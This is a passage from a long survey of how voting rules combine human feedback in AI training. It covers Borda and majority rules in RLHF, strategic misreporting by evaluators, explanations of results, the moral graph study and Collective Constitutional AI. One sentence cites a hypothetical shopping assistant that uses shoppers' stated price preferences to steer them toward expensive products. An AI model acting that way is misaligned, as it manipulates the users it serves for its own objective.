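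An example with 100 voters and 40 options shows why. Sixty voters rank X first and Y second, and the other 40 rank Y first and X last, so X beats Y by 60 to 40. If φ is 0.25, the predictions for about 12 of the 60 will put Y above X, because the two are neighbors in those voters' rankings. The predictions for the other 40 will almost never put X above Y, because 38 options lie between them. The predicted vote is therefore about 52 to 48 for Y. Adding voters in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

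The Borda count gives Y an average of 38.4 points and X 23.4, so errors of this size are very unlikely to change its result. But it would put Y ahead even with perfect information, though 60 of the 100 voters rank X first. Its reliability won't matter to someone who thinks X should win. Robustness to prediction errors can't be the only criterion, since a rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly robust. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because one measures margins in Borda points and the other in majorities.

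They also simulated the Borda count with 100 voters and 40 options. With φ at 0.3 or below, the predictions never reversed any pair. At 0.4, they reversed nearly tied options at most about 3 percent of the time. At 0.9, where a prediction orders two neighboring options correctly only 53 percent of the time, the result for nearly tied options was close to a coin toss. At every noise level, errors became rarer as the gap in scores grew. The simulation included only the Borda count, so it doesn't show how much better that rule is than Copeland's rule in typical cases.

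*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares rules that use only a sample of the voters and options. It measures how far the winning statement falls short of the proportional veto core, a standard that lets a group block options in proportion to its size. A rule designed for that standard did best, followed by the Borda count, Schulze's rule (which is majority-based), instant runoff and plurality. On real election data with no sampling, the Borda count again did best of the four standard rules and plurality did worst, so the Borda count's advantage here doesn't come only from coping with missing information.

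### Holding the vote inside the training process

Conitzer and colleagues propose several designs that apply a stated rule at a specific point in building or running a chatbot. When the rule combines rankings, they write it as F.

| When the vote happens | Who votes | What the vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| Before fitting the reward model | A jury of people who each rank the responses to a prompt | The ranking that the reward model learns from |
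| Between fitting the reward model and training the language model | Simulated people who represent the population | The score of each response |
| During training, without reinforcement learning | Simulated people | The response that the language model learns to imitate |
| When a user sends a prompt | Simulated people | Which of several candidate responses the user gets |

The jury design works as intended if the reward model can match the rankings it receives. Suppose the 23 voters are the jury and F is Ranked Pairs, which gives the collective ranking B, C, A. In that ranking, B wins both of its comparisons, C wins one and A wins none, so fitting a separate score to each response produces the same order. If the developer had pooled the 23 people's comparisons instead, C would have come first. A real reward model shares parameters across responses, which can still distort the order.

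With the same number of rankings, a developer who assigns a jury of 12 people to each prompt can cover only a twelfth as many prompts as one who assigns a single person. Qiu's result suggests that, when there are two outcomes, one opinion per issue is enough to find the answers that agree with the most people. A jury is worth the extra rankings per prompt when the developer wants something else from F, such as a Condorcet winner among several responses.

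Simulated voters can judge every prompt, but voting while the user waits takes a lot of computation. A thousand simulated people rating 20 candidate responses would require 20,000 predictions for one answer. However, the developer could change the rule without retraining the model. The vote could also select several responses, which the system would merge into one reply that briefly lists typical answers.

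### What is lost when a prediction votes for someone

When each person gives few judgments, the best prediction of someone's vote may be the same whatever they said. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people choose frank answers over cautious ones 80 percent of the time, and the other 100 choose cautious answers 80 percent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, on average 260 people choose the cautious answer, and 180 of them come from the group that usually prefers frank ones. Each of the 260 is therefore more likely to choose the frank answer next time. If the system casts everyone's most likely vote, frank answers win 1,000 to 0, although a real vote would be about 740 to 260.

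Adding up the predicted probabilities instead of the most likely votes gives the correct total of 740 to 260. But the predictions for individuals remain poor, and a person with unusual views who has given few answers will look like everyone else. The same concern applies to one proposed remedy for sparse data, which assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work by Kim and colleagues predicted Moral Machine choices better with this method. It does so by drawing each person's model towards what is typical.

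Simulated voters also can't contribute anything new, so they don't help a procedure scale in Klingefjord and colleagues' sense. When those researchers tried their method with 500 Americans and three prompts, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest. Five thousand simulated participants based on the other Americans' answers would probably not have supplied those values. Real participants can also discuss a question and change their minds, while a model reflects the opinions its subject had when the data were collected.

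People may not know that their answers will count as votes. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, described its original purpose as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues write that their work began when they realized the data could also be used to automate decisions. They question whether a victim's gender or profession should count. A visitor who ignores gender gets a weight near zero for it, but the average still includes the weights of people who consider it. In a political decision, that visitor could argue that the car should not consider gender at all.

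Developers can reduce these losses by letting people replace their models with rules they write themselves, as the food project did. Developers can also test the simulation by having the same people vote on a random sample of new cases and counting how often the real result matches the simulated one. This would require far fewer votes than putting every case to a vote, and unlike the 98.2 percent figure for the Moral Machine, it would measure agreement with people's own choices.

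## Can the rule resist people who misreport their views?

All the methods for coping with sparse judgments treat those judgments as genuine. But a participant may exaggerate to gain influence, one person may take part under several names, and an outsider may bribe or pressure participants. A rule that prevents one of these often does nothing to prevent the others.

### Averages and medians

Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators rating a response from 0 to 10. The first thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If everyone is honest, the average is 5. If the first evaluator guesses that the others like the response and reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to that evaluator's true rating of 3. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so misreporting doesn't help.

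Averaging encourages exaggeration because a more extreme rating moves the average further. If the other two evaluators expect the 0, they can each report 9, which brings the average to the 6 they want. Nobody can then gain by changing their report. The result is the same as under the median rule, but the ratings of 0, 9 and 9 misstate all three people's views. A developer who relied on them would think the three disagree much more than they do.

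The median gives evaluators no reason to misreport. If the other two ratings are 6 and 8, the median stays between 6 and 8 whatever the first evaluator reports. Someone who wants a 3 gets a 6 by reporting 3 or 0, and a 7 by reporting 7. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a general version of this for systems whose benefit to each person is a weighted sum of features. A method is strategyproof exactly when other people's reports alone determine which outcomes are available to you, and you get your favorite among them. An average fails the second condition. With the other ratings at 6 and 8, the first evaluator could lower the average to 4.7 by reporting 0, but an honest 3 produces 5.7.

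The median is strategyproof only if each evaluator's sole aim is to bring the group's rating closer to their own. An evaluator who cares about which response wins may still gain by exaggerating:

| Response | Other two ratings | Your honest rating | Median if you are honest | Median if you rate P at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 and 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Q | 7 and 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

A person who prefers option P to option Q may find that Q wins unless they exaggerate. This incentive to exaggerate is a serious limitation for RLHF, where ratings determine which responses the model learns to give. Someone who wants a chatbot to decline questions about assisted dying wants that response to outscore the others and doesn't care about its exact rating.

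The median fits better when the decision is a number. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using it to set thresholds, such as the maximum bias allowed in a deployed system for filtering job applications.

### Exaggeration in ordinary reward models

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the Borda count implicit in RLHF gives evaluators a reason to misreport. Among the 23 voters, one who prefers B, then C, then A can help B by ranking C last. How much this helps B depends on β, which sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table assumes the base model gives the three answers equally often.

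| | Share of answers that are A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, everyone honest | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| β = 1, one voter misreports | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| β = 50, everyone honest | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| β = 50, one voter misreports | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A higher β means the system is trained harder towards the highest score. When β is 1, the voter's lie mostly replaces their second choice with their last choice in the system's outputs, so it usually backfires. When β is 50, the lie makes their favorite ten times as common. Developers who train harder therefore give voters more to gain from lying.

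*Algorithmic Impact* proves that standard RLHF is strategyproof if evaluators always pick the response they value more and the assumptions that make RLHF match a lottery among evaluators also hold. Each person's average benefit then depends only on how often evaluators chose each response to each question. A false label increases how often the response the person likes less is chosen, and it gains them nothing on other questions.

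The extra assumption explains much of the contrast with Kleine Buening and colleagues, who assume that honest evaluators choose with some randomness. Under their assumption, people with weak preferences could gain influence by answering as though they were certain. For example, an evaluator who slightly prefers frank answers might honestly pick them 60 percent of the time, but would benefit from picking them every time.

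An and Du suggest using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, such as those that always elect a Condorcet winner, and modeling groups separately so that nobody can exploit a single average. Rules that are harder to manipulate can still be manipulated, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies. For example, Ranked Pairs elects B from the 23 ballots, but the two voters who rank C, B, A can make C win by both reporting C, A, B. This raises the majority for A over B from 12 to 14, so the rule discards the 13-vote majority for B over C instead of the one for A over B.

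### What strategyproof training costs

Some methods estimate each evaluator's reward function separately and then train the model to maximize the total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how an evaluator can manipulate such a method. In their two-feature example, evaluator 1 values only the first feature (called directness here) and evaluator 2 values only the second (called caution).

| Response | Directness | Caution | Value to evaluator 1 | Value to evaluator 2 | Total |
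|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blunt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The balanced response should win. But if evaluator 1 claims to dislike caution as much as they like directness, the balanced response appears to be worth nothing to them, so its apparent total falls to 0.5 and the blunt response wins. Evaluator 1 gives up little by lying because they don't care about caution. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single evaluator can bring the total benefit close to zero with this kind of lie.

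Max-min training, which protects the worst-off group, can also be manipulated. In the college-advice example, the rule favors mentioning the Pell Grant because leaving it out is worth only 2 to low-income students. If the high-income students claimed that mentioning it was worth only 1 to them, the rule would favor leaving it out.

Making the method strategyproof can also reduce its benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k evaluators delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable benefit in the worst case. Their proof treats the training method as a voting rule, which can be strategyproof only if it follows one fixed voter or always chooses from the same two options. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following one evaluator gives an average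 benefit of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the compromise. The problem remains even when the developer knows everyone's reported preferences exactly, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The loss can be much smaller if people mostly agree.

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption: the model can change each feature of its behavior independently of the others. The balanced and blunt responses don't allow this, since choosing more directness means accepting less caution. With the assumption, they propose a method based on medians:

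1. Estimate each evaluator's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across evaluators. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each possible version of the model by the least favorable medians in the set, and choose the version that does best.

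If the estimates were perfect, this would amount to a majority vote on whether the model should have more or less of each feature. People couldn't get more directness by lying about their views on caution, because the two votes would be separate.

Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an evaluator gains at most a constant times

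κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

by misreporting. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each evaluator makes, and κ is larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behavior poorly. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. With honest evaluators, the average benefit falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

√(d × log(k/δ)/k) + k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n),

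where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best version of the model. Adding evaluators shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term from growing when the number of evaluators doubles, each of them must make roughly four times as many comparisons, which means eight times as many in total. The method therefore suits a small panel whose members each judge a great deal, not something like the Moral Machine, whose visitors made about 14 choices each.

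The first term also relies on the median weight being close to the average weight. In the college-advice example, the median stays on the side of the high-income majority however many students take part. The method prevents people from exaggerating how much they care, but in doing so ignores those who really do care more.

*Algorithmic Impact* makes the same trade-off with a simpler design. It assumes that the developer already has everyone's reported preferences and holds a separate vote on each question the system will face. Each vote counts only which of two responses each person prefers, and it is strategyproof if extra support never makes a response less likely. The lottery among evaluators meets this condition if the developer fixes everyone's chances before seeing any reports. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a single trained model can match this lottery's average benefit to each person,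 exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer need not keep a model for each evaluator.

### Charging people for their influence

A rule that uses payments can take account of how strongly people feel and still make honest reporting their best strategy. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask evaluators what share of the time each answer should be chosen. In their example, one evaluator wants the first of two answers to get 60 percent, and everyone else wants it to get 20 percent. The rule takes the lowest share anyone gives each answer and rescales these shares to total 100 percent.

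When everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets a third of the total. If the lone evaluator reports 87 percent instead, its share rises to 60 percent, exactly what that person wanted, no matter how many others disagree. This rule is easier to exploit than most. With a plain average and nine other evaluators, even a report of 100 percent would raise the first answer's share only from 24 to 28 percent.

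Park and colleagues propose charging each evaluator for the harm their report does to everyone else, an adaptation of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory. With ratings of 3, 6 and 6, if we measure dissatisfaction by the squared distance between a person's rating and the result, the average of 5 gives the least total dissatisfaction. Without the first evaluator, the result would be 6 and the other two would have no dissatisfaction.

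| First evaluator reports | Average | Own dissatisfaction | Charge for harm to the others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (honest) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The lie still moves the average, but the evaluator loses more than they gain. The charge makes each evaluator bear the others' dissatisfaction as well as their own, so each does best when the total is lowest. If the evaluator tells the truth, the rule chooses the result with the lowest total. Park and colleagues prove that, with this charge, honest reporting is each evaluator's best strategy whatever the others report, and that the result maximizes total welfare.

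The proof holds only if everyone's dissatisfaction converts into money at the rate the scheme assumes. If the first evaluator cared ten times as much about each unit of dissatisfaction, their combined dissatisfaction and payment would be 18 if they reported 0 and 42 if they reported honestly. People to whom money means little could therefore still buy influence. Dissenters also pay the most. When everyone is honest, the first evaluator pays 2 and the others pay 0.5 each.

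Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust evaluators' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A company could deduct money from its contractors' pay, but members of the public would have little reason to join a consultation that charged them for unpopular opinions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions two other payment schemes for cases where nobody can check whether an opinion is honest. Output agreement pays people when their answers match, and the Bayesian truth serum pays for answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. Paying for matches discourages careless clicking, but it also gives someone with a minority view a reason to hide it.

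In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) avoid payments by adjusting each evaluator's weight over many rounds according to how accurate their feedback is. They prove that this keeps feedback truthful and that the total loss over T rounds grows only with √T, so the average loss per round approaches zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method assumes evaluators care about the estimated rewards, when they actually care about what the finished model does. It is also unclear what accuracy would mean on a question of values.

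### One person under many names

A strategyproof rule can still be manipulated by someone who opens extra accounts. If the evaluator who rates the response at 3 opens two more accounts and gives the same honest rating from each, the five ratings are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median drops from 6 to 3. Preventing this requires a false-name-proof rule, under which nobody can gain by taking part more than once.

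No rule that follows majorities can be false-name-proof. In a vote between two options, if one more supporter ever improves an option's chance of winning, an existing supporter can do the same by voting again from a second account. A false-name-proof rule can therefore depend on whether an option has any supporters, but not on how many. It could choose an option that everyone supports and toss a coin otherwise, but then one dissenter would have as much power as a million people on the other side.

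A developer who wants the result to depend on how many people hold each view must therefore check identities instead of relying on the rule to prevent repeat voting. This is fairly easy with hired evaluators, because they have contracts. An open website must either let people vote several times or ask them to prove who they are, which may deter those with the most reason to fear exposure.

Giving every account the same total weight, so that prolific evaluators don't dominate, can also make manipulation easier. Someone who splits 1,000 comparisons among five accounts gains nothing if the reward model simply adds up comparisons, but if accounts are weighted equally, that person has five times as much influence as they would with one account.

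### When taking part backfires

Some people may get a better result by not voting. Instant runoff elects A from the 23 ballots, although nine voters rank B first, C second and A last. If four of those nine stay home, B has five first-place votes, C has six and A has eight, so B is eliminated. B's remaining ballots go to C, which beats A by 11 to 8, and the four get their second choice instead of their last.

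Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox, and the participation axiom rules it out. If the four voters in the example joined one at a time, at least one would get a worse result by joining than by staying away.

The Borda count satisfies participation because a new ballot can make Y overtake X only if it gives Y more points, which means the new voter prefers Y. The median also satisfies it under the assumption that makes it strategyproof, because a new rating can only pull the median towards itself. But Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner violates participation when there are at least four options and enough voters. So some of the rules that An and Du recommend as harder to manipulate than the Borda count can leave people worse off for voting.

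Bachmann and colleagues consider participation a basic guarantee for any AI system that accepts input from the people it affects. They point out that such a system could violate this guarantee in a way an election can't, by using people's stated preferences to advance its own objective. For example, a shopping assistant could ask shoppers how much price matters to them and then show expensive products to those who say "not much".

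### Pressure from outside

Klingefjord and colleagues ask for robustness against a resourceful third party, noting that one could bribe the evaluators in RLHF or influence them indirectly through the political climate. Strategyproofness guarantees only that evaluators can't get a model they like better by lying, so it doesn't stop them from lying for a bribe. It also doesn't protect against a campaign whose slogan evaluators sincerely adopt, because they aren't misreporting their views.

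Klingefjord and colleagues' method tries to find the values behind people's slogans. If a participant offers "Abortion is Murder" as a value, a chatbot asks about meaningful choices the person has made and what they paid attention to when making them. The researchers argue that the resulting values are somewhat harder to fabricate, because people learn what to pay attention to by living according to a value. Anyone paid to take part could probably invent a plausible story about a past choice, so the argument is weaker against fraud.

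The choice of rule can still limit how much a bribe can change the result. If an outsider controls four of 41 evaluators, the median can move by at most four places along the ordered list of honest ratings, which is a small change if most ratings are close together. The average can move by almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues also describe research on training methods that tolerate a certain fraction of corrupted comparisons, whatever the motive. These methods deal with bribery better than strategyproofness does, though the developer has to guess how large the fraction might be.

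### How much does strategic misreporting matter?

Conitzer and colleagues consider strategic voting one of the most relevant concerns for AI. They acknowledge that people have less incentive to lie if they don't know the rule or each other's views, but they compare relying on this to protecting a computer by keeping its design secret, which often can't be guaranteed to work. An and Du similarly expect evaluators to become strategic once they understand the rule. Developers who want to publish their rule therefore have a particular reason to choose a strategyproof one.

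Dai and Fleisig are less worried, because there are many options and evaluators give scores. They are right to some extent, since a lie that moves an average by one point among three evaluators moves it by only 0.03 among 100. But the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyze also produce scores for any possible response, and one evaluator can still do great damage in the worst case. Many options and numerical scores are therefore not enough protection. It matters more how many people judge similar questions and whether the method limits each person's influence.

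There is little evidence that evaluators misreport their views. Conitzer et al., Kleine Buening et al. and Park et al. argue from constructed examples and report no observed case of an evaluator misreporting to change a model. Park et al. mention online rating systems, where users may give extreme scores to shift the overall rating, but those users have a stake in the result. A contractor paid per comparison may never use the chatbot, and so has little to gain from misreporting. Members of the public who volunteer for a consultation on abortion or gun control have much stronger reasons to exaggerate, and organized groups can tell their supporters how to answer.

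A developer could measure misreporting by asking two random groups to rate the same responses, telling one group that the average rating will decide the model's behavior and the other that the median will. If the first group gave noticeably more extreme ratings, the difference would show how much people exaggerate when doing so gives them more influence.

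## Can people see why the rule decided as it did?

Publishing a rule lets people check it, but it doesn't necessarily show them why a chatbot answered as it did. Someone who asks for an explanation may want any of three things:

- a statement of the rule, so that anyone could apply it to the same ballots
- a justification of one result, showing from the ballots why this option won
- a trace from people's judgments to a particular response the model gives

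A simple election rule provides the first two. For example, one sentence can explain how the Borda count awards points, and a page of addition shows that C beat B by 25 to 24 among the 23 voters.

RLHF can provide the first without the third. A developer could state its rule completely by publishing the comparisons, who made them, how it treated split votes, the loss function and β. Even then, nobody could work out which comparisons led the model to decline a question about assisted dying, because every comparison slightly changed the same parameters. Klingefjord and colleagues add that even a published comparison doesn't show which value the evaluator had in mind. A developer that builds an axiom into training as a penalty still needs to check the result, since An and Du warn that such constraints can fail silently.

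### Justifying a result from axioms

Adding up the points shows that the organizers applied the Borda count correctly, but it gives the 13 voters who prefer B to C no reason to accept points as the right measure. *Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) therefore presents a way to argue for a result from axioms. Some axioms cover sets of ballots whose result seems obvious, and others connect the results for different sets of ballots. The most important of the connecting axioms is reinforcement, which Dai and Fleisig adapted into their consistency criterion. When ties are possible, reinforcement requires that if any options win in both of two separate groups, exactly those options win the combined vote.

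For the 23 ballots, the argument can go like this:

1. Take four ballots each of A, B, C; of B, C, A; and of C, A, B. Each option is first, second and third equally often, so these 12 ballots should produce a three-way tie.
2. Take four ballots of A, C, B and four of B, C, A. These rankings are exact opposites, so they cancel out, which is another three-way tie.
3. Take one ballot of B, C, A and one of C, B, A. Both put A last and they disagree about B and C, so B and C should tie for first.
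4. One ballot is left, C, B, A, and its winner is C.
5. Only C wins in all four groups, so by reinforcement C should win overall.

H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies axioms of this kind, so no argument from these axioms can support another winner. But the argument persuades only people who accept the axioms. Ranked Pairs also produces a tie on the first 12 ballots and elects C from the other 11, yet it elects B from all 23. Its supporters would reject step 5 because the first 12 ballots contain an 8 to 4 majority for B over C, which they think should still count when someone adds more ballots.

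*Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) defines a justification relative to a chosen list of axioms. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) presents an algorithm that looks for a minimal set of applications of those axioms that rules out every other result. Organizers could ask people to agree on the list before the vote, when nobody knows whom it will favor.

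These arguments can be long. The 23 ballots happen to split up neatly, but in *Explainable Voting*, by Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020), the argument for an example with eight voters and four options works only after copying every ballot 16 times. They prove that the number of steps needed to justify a Borda result grows at most with the square of the number of options, and that for almost every set of ballots it can't grow more slowly. The number of voters matters much less. Their argument for a 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters, is barely longer than the one for eight.

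This approach suits a vote on a handful of principles. Five options make 10 pairs, but 200 organizations eligible for a food donation make 19,900, and an argument that grows with the number of pairs becomes too long for people to read. The approach also requires complete rankings, which chatbot developers lack.

A contrastive explanation is much shorter, because it identifies a smallest change that would have altered the result. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) studies this approach for points-based voting rules. Among the 23 voters, B would have won if one of the two people who ranked C, B, A had swapped C and B. This shows how close the vote was, but not whether the rule was fair.

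One way to explain a winning set of principles is to give each voter a budget and show which principles their money helped to buy. If 100 people with equal budgets choose ten principles, a group of 30 could see which three it paid for. But according to *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026), the same ballots and winners usually allow many such explanations, depending on what one wants to emphasize. An organizer could pick the most flattering one.

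*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a survey, reports user studies in which explanations based on axioms increased people's satisfaction. However, people can be satisfied with an explanation they haven't understood. Asking them to predict the result for a new set of ballots would be a better test of understanding.

### Discretion under published principles

Anyone can read a constitution, which makes it look easier to explain than a set of comparisons, but its principles may conflict or may not apply to the case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often this happens. They used 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. For each principle, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response, if either, followed it better.

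The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Whoever labels such a pair decides which principle takes priority. When no principle favors either response, the labeler can choose either one.

Even when all the applicable principles favored the same response, the human evaluators chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and 14.4 percent of the time in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They borrowed the 21 principles from another project, so the evaluators weren't trying to apply them, and some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o misjudging which response the principles favored. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, but only because it also made those judgments.

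The conflicts between principles are more informative. For each pair of principles, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the evaluators sided with each, then fitted a weight to every principle, as the Bradley-Terry model fits scores to responses. A principle whose weight is 1.1 higher than another's wins about 75 percent of their conflicts. In the harmlessness data, the evaluators sided most with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This order of priority partly reflects the dataset's purpose, but nobody had written it down, so someone who read only the list of principles would not learn it.

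Hollender and Kraiczy treat a constitution's principles as voters to check for unanimity, and developers could use the same idea to settle conflicts between principles openly. In constitutional AI as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model sees several principles and two responses together, and the developer records only how likely the model was to pick each response. If the model judged the responses by one principle at a time, the developer could publish the rule for combining the votes and the votes themselves, for instance four principles for the frank answer and two for the cautious one.

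Giving each principle one vote lets people see how the decision was made, but equal votes are harder to defend for principles than for people. Few people would want obedience to count as much as rejecting cruelty. Whoever drafts the list can also change the result by splitting a principle into several. A constitution with separate entries against harm, cruelty and violence, and one entry for helpfulness, gives caution three votes to one. Deciding whether a response is cruel also takes judgment, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, so each vote still involves some discretion.

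### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to reduce this discretion by asking people which value should guide a model in which situation. Their method works as follows:

1. Each participant picks one of three divisive prompts. In one, a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used.
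2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what an AI system should consider when it answers. It then asks about choices the participant has made and what they paid attention to.
3. The chatbot turns the answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for. One participant's answers about abortion, for example, led to the idea of helping the girl find people in her life with more experience. The participant can edit the card, and the system later merges cards that express the same value.
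4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.

The researchers recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

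Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, which Google's founders designed for web pages. Each value passes part of its score along its arrows to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose people judge D wiser than three other values, and E wiser than D. Three arrows point to D and only one to E, but with PageRank's usual setting E scores about 4.0 and D about 3.6, because E receives most of D's score. So a value that few people thought of can outrank a popular one if people who see both consider it wiser.

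The researchers think this is how expertise rose in the abortion case. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of them, or about 13. As the researchers counted more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly when they simply counted votes. This is one value for one prompt, and having faced a decision is only a rough sign of expertise about it.

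In the survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought their value's position was fair. An appendix cites this as evidence that people endorsed the winning value over their own, but the question doesn't support so strong a claim.

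### How far the trace goes

Klingefjord and colleagues call the graph auditable because a critic could trace a response back to the context and the winning card, then to the arrows that put the card on top, and finally to the conversations that produced it. In constitutional AI, a critic could trace a response back only as far as a general principle.

Such a trace can also reveal steps that participants might object to. The abortion answer that the researchers' software rated most ideological was that an abortion would be murder. The resulting value was placed in a part of the graph about religion, where the winning card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", has the model consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. The researchers count this in the method's favor, but an opponent of abortion could reply that the process had removed the answer's main point, and could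 use the trace to show at which step.

Several features of the study weaken the trace:

- GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and wrote the stories. The researchers acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway people's judgments.
- With three stories each, 500 people make at most 1,500 judgments, an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows. A majority of 15 is a thin basis for a claim that Americans consider one value wiser.
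- Where no value could reconcile two sides, about 4 percent of the time, the graph gives no recommendation and leaves the choice to the model.
- The evidence of fairness consists of participants' own reports, all from one country. The researchers say they don't know how the method would work in very different cultures.

The most serious gap is that the researchers had not trained a model on the graph. They did show a conversation about a child who refuses his medication, in which GPT-4 was told to look up suitable cards and follow them. A reader can see which card applied at each turn. If developers instead used the graph for training, the cards would determine which responses were rewarded, but the finished model would answer from its parameters. Users would then have to infer which value it had followed.

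Buyl and colleagues found that priorities can get lost at this stage. They ranked the 21 principles by how strongly the human evaluators favored them, then did the same for models trained on the evaluators' choices. For the harmlessness data, the table gives the share of pairs of principles that each model ordered differently from the evaluators. A random order would differ on half the pairs on average.

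| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to people's choices | 14% | 21% |
| Language model before RLHF | 69% | 39% |
| Language model after RLHF with that reward model | 71% | 44% |

The reward models learned the evaluators' priorities fairly well, but training the language models against them did not bring the language models closer to those priorities. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, so developers with more resources may do better. The researchers also had each language model choose between two existing responses, and a model may apply different priorities when it writes its own.

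*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that audits of this type can miss problems for that reason. A fixed pair of responses can't show how often a model would ask a clarifying question, refuse, or let its earlier answers influence a later one. So to test whether a model follows the moral graph, a developer would have to sample the model's own responses in each context and have people who don't know which card won judge which card each response follows.

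Tracing a response back to particular people would be harder still. The equivalent of a contrastive explanation would be to remove one group's comparisons, retrain the model and see which answers change. A developer might be able to afford this for a few large groups. For one person among thousands, random differences between training runs would probably hide the effect.

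## Which rules have public-input projects chosen, and for what reasons?

Several projects that asked people how an AI system should behave have published the rules they used to combine the answers. The food charity project used the Borda count, the abortion pilot used a method that represents groups in proportion to their size, and the moral graph study ranked values with PageRank. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used a score that rewards agreement between opposing groups. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses a majority-based rule. OpenAI has also consulted the public, but its staff decided what to do with the results.

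### A constitution from 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic's employees chose the principles that its chatbot, Claude, learned to follow. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing a model's values, and describes an experiment in which members of the public wrote and voted on principles instead. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says that written principles are easier for the public to understand and influence than traditional training methods.

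*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers recruited 1,002 US adults matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. They accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because others had submitted confused or off-topic statements in pilots. Huang and colleagues assume that this did not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But many people who have heard of a product have never talked about it, so the sample probably left out a large part of the public.

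Participants used Polis, where they could vote to agree, disagree or pass on each statement. The organizers started with 21 statements of their own, and each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 per participant.

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles could not meet, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. The organizers therefore controlled which options stayed on the list, although the public had written most of them.

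### How group-aware consensus works

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-aware consensus, which it calculates in four steps:

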